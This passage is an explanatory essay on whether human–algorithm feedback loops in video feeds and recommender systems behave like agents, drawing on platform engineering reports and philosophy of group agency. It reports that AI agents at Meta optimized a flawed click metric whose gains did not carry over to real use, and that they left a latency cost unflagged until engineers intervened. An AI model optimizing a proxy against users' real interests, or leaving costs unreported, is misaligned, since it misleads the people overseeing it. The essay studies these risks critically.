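# Whether feedback loops between people and algorithms behave like agents

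## How people, algorithms and engineers form a feedback loop

A human–algorithm feedback loop is a cycle in which people's behaviour trains or tunes an algorithm whose output then changes their behaviour. Video feeds, online shops, navigation apps and chatbots all contain such loops. For example, a shop's software recommends what earlier customers bought, new customers buy some of it, and those purchases shape the next round of recommendations. Most research on these loops is about their side effects. A smaller body of writing is about whether the software, users, engineers and company together behave like an agent, with goals that none of them chose and some ability to get round attempts to change it.

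Similar loops existed long before anyone trained a model on clicks. Librarians recommended books, and television advertising affected sales. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo et al., 2023) uses "coevolution" for the process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other, and lists what is new about it. Recommendation software is on every large platform, adapts to each person, records both the suggestion and the response, retrains quickly with little human oversight, and handles an enormous number of interactions. The paper uses traffic to illustrate the side effects. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps gave each driver a route that made sense for that driver, but together they sent so many drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways.

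### The fast cycle: viewers, models and creators

Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, is a useful example because Meta has described it in some detail. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, software first gathers videos that a user might be shown, and a lightweight model narrows them to between 10 and 100. Other models then predict how long the user would watch each video and whether they would finish it, like it, skip it, hide it or ask to see less of that kind. The system turns these predictions into a score and sorts the videos by it. Because the inputs include what the user recently watched and liked, and how many other people watched the video to the end, today's ranking depends on how people reacted to earlier rankings.

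Meta's engineering post *Friend bubbles* (2026) gives an example of this loop in a feature that marks videos a user's friends have reacted to. At first the ranking models placed these videos too low because they had no information about how close the viewer and the friend were. Engineers added that information. They also added a term to the ranking formula for the probability that someone engages with a video after seeing a friend's bubble on it, with tunable weights to balance it against the other terms. Reactions to the bubbles then feed back into training, in what Meta calls a "continuous feedback loop".

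Each of these models is a narrow optimizer, a program that improves one measured quantity, such as predicted clicks, in one domain. A model that estimates watch length has no term for how the viewer feels afterward.

The viewers change too. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on partisanship. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had switched the algorithm off and found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after the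 algorithm was switched off. Part of the loop's effect on people therefore persists in their follow lists without the algorithm.

Creators are the remaining link in the loop. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators moderate comments, collects earlier findings that creators adjust their work to what they believe the algorithm favours. Some think it favours provocation, so they make clickbait, while others directly ask viewers for comments. These beliefs may be wrong, but creators who act on them still change what the model ranks.

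Facebook staff measured how strongly creators respond to a larger audience. In *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022) randomly picked 2% of creators on Facebook's main feed and showed their posts to more of their followers. These creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group, but posted only 0.19% more. When the researchers split creators by a trait that predicted responsiveness, one group posted about 1.5% more and the other about 0.1% more. The test measured only how much people posted, so it could not detect changes in what they posted, such as an angrier tone.

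Facebook acted on the result by training a model to score each creator's responsiveness and adding that score to the ranking. The ranking now takes account of its own effect on what people will make next. A simple example with two creators and two periods shows the reasoning. Creator A's post is worth v₁ to a viewer, and A will not post again whatever happens. Creator B's post is worth less, v₂, but B will post again if the first post gets a reaction. If a future post counts for a fraction β of a present one, the software should show B whenever (1 + β)v₂ > v₁. With β at 0.9, it should show B even if B's posts are worth only a little more than half as much as A's.

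### The slow cycle: experiments and metrics

Engineers also keep changing the ranking system itself over weeks and months. They evaluate changes mainly with A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. *UniFormer* (2026) describes a typical case at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, where a new model ran for seven days on 5% of the traffic. Time spent in the main app rose by 0.102%, watch time rose by 0.729%, and likes and comments also increased. The engineers counted this as a success.

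Watch time here is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone actually wants. Engineers at YouTube have written down how the fast and slow cycles fit together. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, treat the problem as one optimization inside another:

θ*(Φ) = argmin over θ of L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = argmax over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

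The first line is the fast cycle. Training finds the model weights θ that minimise a loss L on the logged behaviour D, given a configuration Φ, which covers the network design, the training method and the definition of the reward. The second line is the slow cycle, a search for the configuration whose trained model does best on M, the "north star" business metrics that can only be measured in live experiments, while costs G stay under a limit C. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a lower L may not improve M, because a model can get better at a badly defined reward while users get less satisfied.

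People used to do all of the searching in the second line. At YouTube, language models now do much of it. One AI agent proposes changes and tests them on stored data, and a second chooses which changes to test in live experiments and when to stop those experiments. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the metrics at the end. People also wrote the list of online metrics in the agents' instructions and ranked them by importance. The team used to run between one and ten experiments a week and now runs roughly a hundred. In one launch, the agent changed the reward by adding a factor for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, and the main metric for that part of YouTube rose by 0.17%.

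A similar project at Meta shows what people contribute in practice. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) used AI agents to improve the model that ranks search suggestions for a platform with over a billion requests a day. In 31 days the agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325, and the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23%. In an earlier version of the project, the agents were improving click prediction, but the metric gave too much credit for easy cases in which people were going straight to a page they already knew. Improvements on the metric therefore often failed to carry over to real use. Engineers noticed this and replaced the metric. The new model also made the page slower to appear, a drawback that Li and colleagues say an agent optimizing only quality would not bring up. In both cases the agents ran the search automatically, and people recognized that its goal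 was wrong or incomplete.

The engineers' managers decide what counts as success. *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (Lee, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a deposition by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that jurors in New Mexico watched in March 2026. He said that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals", and that the company had focused on other metrics since some time in 2017. At a separate trial in Los Angeles, a plaintiff's lawyer showed internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg answered that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. The two sides disagree about what the company was aiming at, but neither disputes that executives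 can choose its aims.

Engineers can also choose to measure something better. In Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026), engineers concede that watch time and likes miss much of what people care about. They asked viewers how well videos matched their interests and found that the existing rules for identifying a match were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the answers raised that to 63.2%, and its predictions now feed into the ranking. But Meta still calls the change a success partly because engagement and retention rose. It doesn't say whether it would have kept a version that pleased viewers more but brought them back less often.

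### Why accurate prediction can still serve people badly

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Kristina Lerman (2026), a computer scientist at Indiana University, uses the term "functional misalignment" for a gap built into the software on digital platforms. The software is tuned to predict and increase measurable behaviour, which is different from what its users need or care about. "Functional" means that the system does its job, even though the job is slightly the wrong one. She proposes three mechanisms.

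One bias in this loop is towards observable behaviour. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic responses (System 1) from slow, deliberate ones (System 2). Clicks and swipes are mostly fast responses, which are easier to predict because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A model trained on such data therefore mainly represents people's automatic responses.

Feedback can then turn small early differences in the biased signal into large ones. People's behaviour becomes data that trains the algorithm, and the algorithm determines what people see, which shapes their behaviour. Lerman's best evidence is MusicLab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs took most of the downloads, but which songs won varied widely between identical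 copies of the site, and quality, as measured in a control group, was a poor guide to success. The popularity ranking and the participants' choices were enough to produce these results without personalisation or machine learning.

The third mechanism is collective. Lerman argues that these dynamics add up across millions of users to polarization, distorted ideas of what others think, and hostility between groups. This is the least secure of the three mechanisms. Lerman notes that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental health problems, and her paper puts existing findings into one framework without testing the framework as a whole. But her point about remedies does not depend on this mechanism. If the problem lies in the objective, more data and better models will not fix it and may speed it up. This is consistent with a mathematical model that Pedreschi and colleagues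 review, in which a perfectly accurate recommender made users' interests degenerate quickly, while randomness and a larger pool of items slowed the process.

### What researchers have not yet measured

Almost nobody outside the platforms can observe a real feedback loop. Pedreschi and colleagues explain that this would require a record, for each round, of what the software recommended, how users reacted, and how the next training run used those reactions. Existing datasets usually contain only the users' choices, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. Basic questions therefore remain open, such as how many rounds it takes before the variety of people's purchases changes, or how much of an observed change comes from the software influencing people and how much from people influencing the software.

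A/B tests cannot compare the loop with its absence. A week-long test on 5% of users compares two rankers inside a loop that is already running, with the same creators supplying both. *Social Physics* (2026) notes more generally that algorithmic systems intervene at scale "often without an untreated control group". Related research on people working alongside AI has a similar gap. Of the 50 works that *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews, 23 involve no adaptation, 20 involve adaptation in one direction, and only seven involve people and software adapting to each other.

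Simulations are the usual substitute, and their results are still changing. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, October 2025) reported a systematic trade-off in which the loop led each person to consume a wider range of things while overall demand concentrated on a few popular items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, February 2026) simulated online retail and music streaming with periodic retraining. It found that individual variety may rise as people rely more on recommendations, but that the effect on collective demand depends on the recommender and the market. Demand often became more concentrated, but not always, which is a reason to be wary of any theory that all such loops lead to the same outcome.

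### Control loops, goals and agents

The word "loop" covers at least two different things, and the question of agency depends on the difference between them. A control loop, such as a thermostat, detects departures from some state and pushes back towards it. MusicLab is close to the opposite, since its feedback enlarged small departures and nothing pulled the runs back towards a common result.

A system is goal-directed, as the term is used here, if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and by different means. A thermostat can start from different temperatures, but it has only one means of reaching its target, so if someone opens a window, it can only run the heater for longer. An ant colony can also vary its means. If a branch blocks a trail, the foragers establish a new one around it, even though no ant has a plan.

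An agent is a system organised to pursue goals based on its representations of the world. Whether an ant colony qualifies depends on whether a scent trail counts as a representation of where the food is, and reasonable people disagree about that. A market probably does not qualify. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, drinkers cut back, growers elsewhere plant more, and the shortage eases. This looks like a control loop that works by varied means, but the market contains no representation of an eased shortage as a goal. It can also produce a bubble, in which rising prices attract buyers who expect further rises. A company is a much better candidate because its board writes down a target, its staff collect figures and compare them with the target, and its managers drop plans that are not working.

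A video feed has a fast cycle that can amplify, as MusicLab's did, and a slow cycle that looks goal-directed. The YouTube agents changed the training method, the network and the reward, on two different parts of the site, and most of the changes they launched raised the metrics. But people had written those metrics into the agents' instructions, so the dispute is over what the goal-directedness belongs to, not whether it exists. Drawing the loop does not settle this. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) took a standard engineering diagram, in which a human supervisor oversees an automated process, and fitted the recommendation loop to it in two ways, once with the user as supervisor and once with the model.

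### Three questions and five answers

Arguments about whether a feedback loop is an agent tend to conflate three questions: whether treating the loop as an agent predicts its behaviour well, whether it is an agent, and whether anyone should hold it responsible. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. In what philosophers call the intentional stance, one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. This works tolerably well on a thermostat, which one can treat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, but few people conclude that the thermostat is an agent. A dog is an agent by most accounts, but courts do not hold dogs legally responsible. A court can also fine a company without first deciding whether the company has goals beyond those of its staff. The three questions also require different evidence. Successful forecasts bear on prediction, facts about internal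 organisation bear on agency, and responsibility depends on who could have acted otherwise and on what blame or liability would achieve.

There are five main views on where the agency lies. The first is that the platform and its users together form an agent, a "social machine" made up of software and people. The second is that the agent is the company, which sets the metric, runs the experiments and keeps the revenue. Critics of the second view hold a third, that only the people in the company are agents and "the company decided" is shorthand for what some of them did. The fourth is that there is no agent, only a self-sustaining process that is likely to end in much the same way whoever fills the roles. The fifth is that the agent is the trained model, which has come to pursue a goal of its own.

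## The view that a platform and its users together are an agent

In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo argue that YouTube's recommendation software and the site's viewers are parts of a single agent. Most viewers do not know they are part of it, and none can steer it.

The argument starts from the "social machine", a term that Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti introduced in 1999. A social machine is a system whose parts include people as well as software or other equipment, all connected by a standard interface. It does not have to involve a computer. On a car assembly line, workers and machines carry out fixed operations in a fixed order, and it doesn't matter which of them does each one. A bureaucracy connects its officials through forms. Uber sends a request to a driver's phone, and a robot could replace the driver without any other change to the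 system. In each case the interface limits what participants can do or report, so the system can run without anyone knowing what they are thinking.

### The argument step by step

In this argument, an agent is any system whose actions change at least one variable in its environment. This definition is much weaker than the one in the previous section, which required representations of the world. It covers organisms, artefacts and organisations.

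An agent is autonomous if its internal states determine what it does, in a way that depends on its past and present interactions with its environment. If an outside controller picks its actions, the agent is "heteronomous". An excavator is heteronomous because a driver works the levers, but the excavator and driver together are autonomous. An agent can also be autonomous when something else has fixed its goal. For example, eels don't choose the Sargasso Sea as the destination of their migration, but each eel responds to its own situation on the way.

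An autonomous agent is teleological, or goal-driven, if one can model it as choosing actions for their expected results. It doesn't have to choose the best action, but on average it must do better than random at bringing about some outcome, which then counts as its goal. Written as a formula, where U scores the outcomes, π is the system's way of choosing and ρ chooses among the same actions at random, the condition is

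E[U | π] > E[U | ρ] for some U.

Cristianini and colleagues call an agent intelligent if it makes informed decisions of this kind.

They then separate the "micro" level of the individual participant from the "macro" level of the whole system. At the micro level, a YouTube viewer picks videos for entertainment or information, and those choices help determine what the software shows to other people. At the macro level, the system selects videos that raise clicks and expected watch time far more than a random selection would. It therefore meets all the definitions above, and its goal can conflict with that of a viewer, who may want to be entertained in as little time as possible.

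Cristianini and colleagues count the viewers as part of the agent because the software relies on them for judgements that it cannot make itself. A spam filter, for example, may classify a message by how other people have treated similar ones. Someone who accepted most of this account could still say that the agent is the software and the viewers are its environment, since a chess player learns from opponents without the opponents becoming part of the player. Cristianini and colleagues compare the combination of software and people with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man follows a manual to answer Chinese messages that he does not understand. A standard response is that the man, the manual and the stationery together understand Chinese. Cristianini and colleagues hold that a combination like this could be goal-driven even if the man had no such goal, but they take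 no position on understanding.

The viewers are both parts of the agent and what it acts on. This is odd, but it doesn't refute the view, because a body that regulates its own temperature also acts on its own parts. It means, though, that whoever describes the agent partly chooses its boundary.

### The ESP game and Mechanical Turk

The clearest example of a gap between the two levels is the ESP game, an online guessing game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004. The site shows the same image to two randomly paired strangers, who score points if they type the same word. They cannot communicate, and the game forbids some words, so each player's best strategy is to type the allowed word that the image would most likely suggest to a stranger. A matching word is therefore probably a good description of the image. The players get points, and the site gets a label it can use for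 training or search.

Cristianini and colleagues report that 5,000 people can label more than 400 million images this way in a month. This must be an extrapolation from shorter periods of play, since each person would have to label nearly two images a minute, day and night. The figure still gives an idea of how much useful work a system can get from people who are trying to do something else.

They identify the goal of such a system with its Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. This explains why no single player controls the result. Someone who types nonsense loses points and barely affects the labels. But a game can have more than one equilibrium. If all the players agreed to type "a" for every image, they would match every time and nobody would gain by changing, but the labels would be worthless. Random pairing and the ban on communication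 make such an agreement hard to arrange, so the game's tendency to produce good labels depends heavily on rules its designers chose.

People also label images on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, but Cristianini and colleagues do not count the resulting system as an autonomous agent. A customer who wants a million images labelled writes the instructions and sets the payment, and workers follow the instructions. The customer controls the work, as the driver controls the excavator. At YouTube, by contrast, people give the system a goal, such as more watch time, and let it select the videos.

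The contrast is one of degree. Mighty AI, a company that paid people to label images for computer vision, used machine learning to work out which jobs each worker did best and assigned them accordingly. Its customers decided what work was needed, but the system made some of the choices about how to do it. The ESP game also falls in between. Its players choose their own words, but Cristianini and colleagues say only that the overall system "can be made autonomous very easily", for instance by having it select players and images to label as many photos as possible.

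### Purpose in cybernetics

The idea that one can find a machine's purpose in its behaviour comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces one of the field's founding papers to the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

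In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) propose studying an object by its inputs and outputs, without looking at its internal organisation. They call behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They admit that this is vague but deny that it covers every machine. A roulette wheel has no purpose in their sense because it is built to be random. A clock is useful to its owner but also has no purpose, because its movement isn't directed towards a final condition, whereas a torpedo that seeks its target does have one.

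Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal guides the movement. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological if it is too fast for any signal from the fly to correct it. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input and corrects nothing. Negative feedback can also fail if the corrections are too strong. A machine following a moving light may overshoot, turn back too far, and swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake increasingly as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

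Cristianini and colleagues cite this 1943 paper for their own account of purpose, but they drop its requirement of error correction and ask only that a system do better than random choice. It's not obvious that a video feed would meet the original requirement. The error that training reduces is the gap between predicted and actual viewing, not between actual viewing and some desired amount. The slower cycle of experiments comes closer to meeting the requirement, because engineers compare the metrics with what they want and adjust the system.

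Philosophers soon attacked the behavioural approach. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that its definition of behaviour is so broad that a motionless object counts as behaving whenever things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year with the example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask whether our analysis of the car's behaviour would differ in any important way if mechanical sensors and controls were steering it instead of a person.

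The man on the road has to jump out of the way in both cases, but a court would want to know whether a driver meant to murder him or an engineer had built a dangerous machine. The example therefore supports using goals to predict what a system will do. It gives much less support to the claim that the system is an agent in any stronger sense, or that it is the right thing to blame.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

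Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, summed up the cybernetic view of purpose in the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does." He repeated it in *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), an address at the University of Valladolid. Quality Digest quotes his view that a good observer will work out a system's purpose from its actions and the state they lead to.

The maxim matters to the argument about platforms because it separates a system's purpose from anyone's intentions. On eBay, each bidder wants to pay as little as possible and to hide the most they would pay, but the auction still identifies whoever will pay the most. Cristianini and colleagues treat finding that bidder as the goal of the system, though it is not the goal of any bidder.

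There are good reasons to doubt the maxim as a general rule. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose title uses the maxim's acronym, gives the example of New York's buses. Most people would say that the buses' purpose is to carry passengers and that their carbon dioxide emissions are a side effect, but the maxim gives no basis for the distinction. Beer also said that it is pointless to claim that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. The post's counterexample is Iran's intelligence service, which has often failed to keep Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. If we assume that the service is trying to prevent infiltration, we can expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli communications. Rejecting that assumption because the service keeps failing would make our predictions worse. This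 is a strong objection because cyberneticians wanted the concept of purpose mainly for prediction.

The post also discusses a reader's defence of the maxim, which cites Donella Meadows, a systems theorist who recommended deducing a system's purpose from watching how it behaves for a while. The reader adds that some systems seem to adapt and keep heading towards the same result even when people push against them. The blogger accepts that it makes sense to speak of purpose this way for undesigned systems with no humans in them. That doesn't help much with YouTube, which has both designers and users.

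The side-effect problem arises in Cristianini and colleagues' own examples. They say the purpose of the ESP game is to label images. YouTube's viewers also label its catalogue, through their clicks and viewing, but Cristianini and colleagues call that labelling a side effect. If a system's purpose is simply what it does, labelling is a purpose of both systems.

A better test is to change the circumstances and see which results the system still produces. If New York's buses were electric, they would emit far less carbon dioxide but still carry passengers. If detailed labels stopped helping YouTube's software predict what people will watch, training would give them less weight. But if one kind of video stopped holding viewers' attention, training would shift the recommendations to another kind. By this test, carrying passengers and holding attention are goals, while emitting carbon dioxide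 and using detailed labels are not. This is close to what Meadows's defender meant, and it fits the previous section's definition of goal-directedness. But the test requires experiments on the system, or at least a good model of it, rather than just observation of what it usually does.

### Thermostats and markets

The condition of doing better than random is very easy to satisfy. Cristianini and colleagues call a thermostat an autonomous agent, and they count keeping a steady state as pursuing a goal. A thermostat also senses the temperature, so it qualifies as intelligent too. They include markets in their list of social machines and compare the ESP game to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", through which people pursuing their own interests serve an overall end.

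One can accept thermostats as very simple agents and still find the definition too weak, because it allows any outcome to be a goal. A thermostat wired backwards runs the heater only when the room is already warm, so warm rooms get hotter and cold rooms stay cold. It does better than random at producing extreme temperatures, so the definition would make extreme temperatures its goal. The MusicLab experiment raises a similar problem, since concentrating downloads on a few songs would count as a goal of the site and its listeners. Both cases fail the 1943 test for teleological behaviour because their feedback is positive.

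Cristianini and colleagues' best reply is that they mean systems one can "fruitfully" describe in terms of goals. Saying that the faulty thermostat seeks extremes adds nothing to a description of its wiring. Nobody could predict YouTube's recommendations by reading the model's weights, but one can predict a good deal about them from knowing that the system favours watch time. They could add that the standard definition of an agent in AI research is just as broad, and that nobody thinks calling a chess program an agent implies that it has a mind.

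I think this reply works, but it has a price.

This definition makes agency depend on how useful a description is, so it is more relevant to predicting the system than to establishing what the system is. If a thermostat is an agent, then calling YouTube an agent gives no reason to expect that it will protect itself or find ways round a rule. The philosopher Philip Pettit requires much more of a group agent, including judgements of its own. Later sections discuss his conditions and the formal measures intended to replace "fruitfully" with a number.

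### Whether people outside the system set its goal

Cristianini and colleagues say that an agent's designer normally sets its goal. They also say that one cannot derive a system's purpose from its designer's intention, and that designers may fail to give a complex system the goal they had in mind. These statements can all be true if the goal that designers write into a system differs from what they hoped to achieve by it. In their video example, the viewers want entertainment and the system maximises clicks. The designers may want people to find relevant and beneficial content, but they chose clicks as the objective and did not get what they wanted.

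Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A man wishes on a magic talisman for £200, then learns that his son has died in an accident at work and that the company is paying £200 in consolation. Wiener also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than anyone will buy. He concludes that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

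In these examples the machine's only purpose is the one somebody gave it. Cristianini and colleagues also raise a more radical possibility, that the interaction of software and users produces a goal nobody specified. They ask whether fake news might spread as a result of social media systems "having their own goals". But if a feed spreads false stories because people click on them, the stories are a means to its existing goal of getting clicks. A feed that kept spreading false stories when true ones would get more clicks would be better evidence of a new goal. Cristianini and colleagues offer no such case, so their argument supports the claim about badly chosen goals much better than the claim about new ones.

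### What an off switch proves

Cristianini and colleagues say that the system formed by a platform and its users is "not under the control of a driver", and they cite social network companies' trouble stopping certain content from circulating. This seems to conflict with what companies do every week. Engineers add and remove ranking rules, and X can give a user a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one.

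Autonomy in their sense depends on what selects a system's actions, so a system can be autonomous even if someone else can switch it off. For example, an employer can dismiss an employee who has been making her own decisions, and anyone can unplug a thermostat.

It does count against the separate claim about control, at least for the company. That claim is convincing for viewers, since one person among millions can hardly change what the feed does overall. For the company, the evidence is mixed. Switching off a rule is easy, but getting a particular result from millions of people by changing the rules they act under is hard. Mechanism design, the branch of game theory that deals with this, works for auctions and a few other special cases. Cristianini and colleagues also doubt whether Facebook could stay profitable if it radically redesigned its personalised advertising. But that concerns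 the cost of using control, and a company that keeps a rule because removing it would lose money has still made a decision.

Wiener argues that the power to stop a machine may not be enough to prevent a disaster, because people also need to know when to use it. He describes checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who programmed them. Their makers could have stopped them at any time but could not foresee their tactics. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he cannot sense their position. If a machine works faster than people can follow, they may be able to turn it off but not know that they should.

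Speed is less of a problem for a ranking rule, because engineers can test it for a week before launching it, but the lack of information remains. A company that counts creators' posts but doesn't measure how angry those posts are, as Facebook did, will not know when to reverse a change in tone. A company's control therefore depends partly on what it chooses to measure, and it can choose to measure more, as Meta did with its viewer survey.

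If an excavator becomes autonomous once we count the driver as part of it, we need a reason to leave the engineers out of the social machine. Cristianini and colleagues treat designers as outsiders who set goals, which means that the software and its users have outside controllers who can change the goal at any time. If we count the engineers as parts, the system has a driver, but one who acts over weeks while the software acts in fractions of a second. Wiener warned that problems arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. The larger system also includes the people who choose the metrics, and nearly all of them work for one company.

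## The view that the company is the agent, and the reply that only its people are

Christian List and Philip Pettit, the philosophers who developed the best-known theory of group agents, would say that the agent is that company. They argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised collectives, including firms, courts and states, have beliefs and goals of their own. On this account, YouTube's viewers are outside the agent, and the recommendation software is one of its tools.

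Critics reply that the only agents in a company are its staff. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters to anyone trying to change what a company does. If only the people have goals, changing the minds of the right people should be enough, but if the company has a goal that doesn't depend on who works there, new managers may end up pursuing the old goal.

### What a collective needs in order to be an agent

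*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives three conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that encode how it would like things to be, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those representations.

Pettit's example is a kitchen robot whose job is to stand fallen bottles upright. Its sensors register where the bottles are and which have fallen, and its arm moves accordingly. One success would be little evidence that the robot is an agent, because a lucky knock can also right a bottle. Pettit therefore requires the robot to succeed reliably when its situation changes, such as when someone moves the bottles to another shelf, and when its internal condition changes, such as when its battery is low.

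A platform company can meet these conditions. Meta's usage figures and viewer surveys serve as its representations, and its milestones for daily Instagram use record one of its goals. If a rival app draws users away, the engineers try something else. Most of the internal variation is in the staff. When an engineer resigns, her successor works towards the same milestone from the same dashboard.

The bond market fails the test, although journalists often write that it "wants" a smaller deficit or has "punished" a government. In Pettit's view, the bond market is only a network of traders. Each trader has beliefs and goals, and their trades together set a price, but nobody in the market works out what the market as a whole should think. If two prices imply inconsistent forecasts, a trader may remove the inconsistency, but only to make money from it. In a company, by contrast, someone whose job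 is to reconcile two departments' forecasts does so on the company's behalf.

Like the traders, YouTube's viewers never adopt a common view or accept a role in carrying one out. List also excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and even workers on strike, who share an aim and act together yet remain separate agents. But a group can be an agent even if its members disagree, as when a company pursues a goal that half its staff dislike.

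### Three executives vote on a launch

List and Pettit think a company's judgments are its own mainly because of a voting puzzle that Pettit named the discursive dilemma. Suppose three executives run a platform by majority vote and have agreed to launch a feature only if it is both legal and safe.

| | Is it legal? | Is it safe? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive B | Yes | No | No |
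| Executive C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each executive's are consistent. Most executives judge the feature legal and most judge it safe, but most reject the launch that follows from those two judgments.

Replacing majority voting with some other threshold would not help. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee that the group reaches a consistent verdict on every question if the rule allows members any consistent set of opinions, counts the members equally, and settles every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

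The executives' votes are enough to prove it for three people. Under such a rule, only the number of people who accept a proposition matters. If two out of three are enough, the company contradicts itself, because it accepts that the feature is legal and that it is safe, but also accepts B and C's view that it is not both. If two are not enough, the company rejects the claim that the feature is legal, so it must accept that the feature is illegal. Only C believes that, so one person must be enough. But A alone believes that the feature is both legal and safe, so the company must accept that too, which contradicts its view that the feature is illegal.

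A real company has to give up either an agreed reason for its decision or majority support for it. If the executives vote only on the launch, they will cancel it but have no agreed reason to give a regulator, since majorities think the feature legal and safe. If they vote on the two conditions and let the answers decide, they will launch a feature that two of the three oppose. The second procedure can even produce a decision that nobody supports. If the feature must also be affordable, and each executive doubts a different one of the three conditions, every condition passes by two votes to one and the company launches a feature that all three oppose.

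This is why List and Pettit say that a group's judgment is not a simple function of its members' judgments. The members' opinions still determine the company's position on a launch, given a voting procedure. But to work out that position, one needs to know the procedure and the members' opinions on legality and safety, not just their opinions on the launch.

The theorem assumes that members count equally. A company in which one person decides everything avoids the dilemma, because that person's opinions become the company's. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta's shareholder meetings, and when he settles a question personally, "Meta thinks" may well be shorthand for what he thinks. List and Pettit's case is stronger for the many decisions in which lawyers judge legality, safety staff judge safety and a product manager combines the answers, because nobody has to have considered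 the whole question.

### Whether explanations need the company

List adds an argument from explanation, because an unusual way of combining votes does not by itself make an agent. Social scientists cannot explain what some collectives do without treating them as agents with goals. If we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has that property, just as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. So we have a provisional reason to think that these collectives are agents. List points out that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

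List's account is stricter than the intentional stance. For Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who introduced that idea, a system counts as an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behavior usefully and extensively. List treats successful prediction only as evidence that the system meets his three conditions. A company might therefore be easy to predict as an agent and still have no states that function as beliefs.

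The view that the company is the agent is weakest in its claim that explanations need the company at all. Economists also model firms as sets of contracts between owners, managers and staff who each pursue their own ends. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks whether group agency is real or a fiction, and in another paper he denies that ascribing agency to groups helps predict or explain what they do. He argues that List and Pettit have not fully appreciated what follows when members act strategically.

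The executives' vote can illustrate the objection. Suppose they vote on the two conditions separately, and B, who thinks the feature is legal but unsafe, badly wants to stop it. If she votes honestly, the company launches. If she pretends to think it illegal, the legality condition fails by two votes to one and the company doesn't launch. An observer who knew the voting rule and everyone's sincere opinions would wrongly predict a launch, unless they also knew what B wanted.

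This objection is good when a few identifiable people decide. It is weaker when the task is to forecast what a large platform will do to its feed next year. Thousands of employees contribute to that, some no doubt strategically, and an outsider could probably predict it better from the company's targets and its past reactions to missing them than from anything she could learn about individual engineers. But the individualist can answer that this is only because the outsider knows too little about the employees, and that someone who knew them all well enough might be able to make the forecast without treating the company as an agent.

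### The case that only people act

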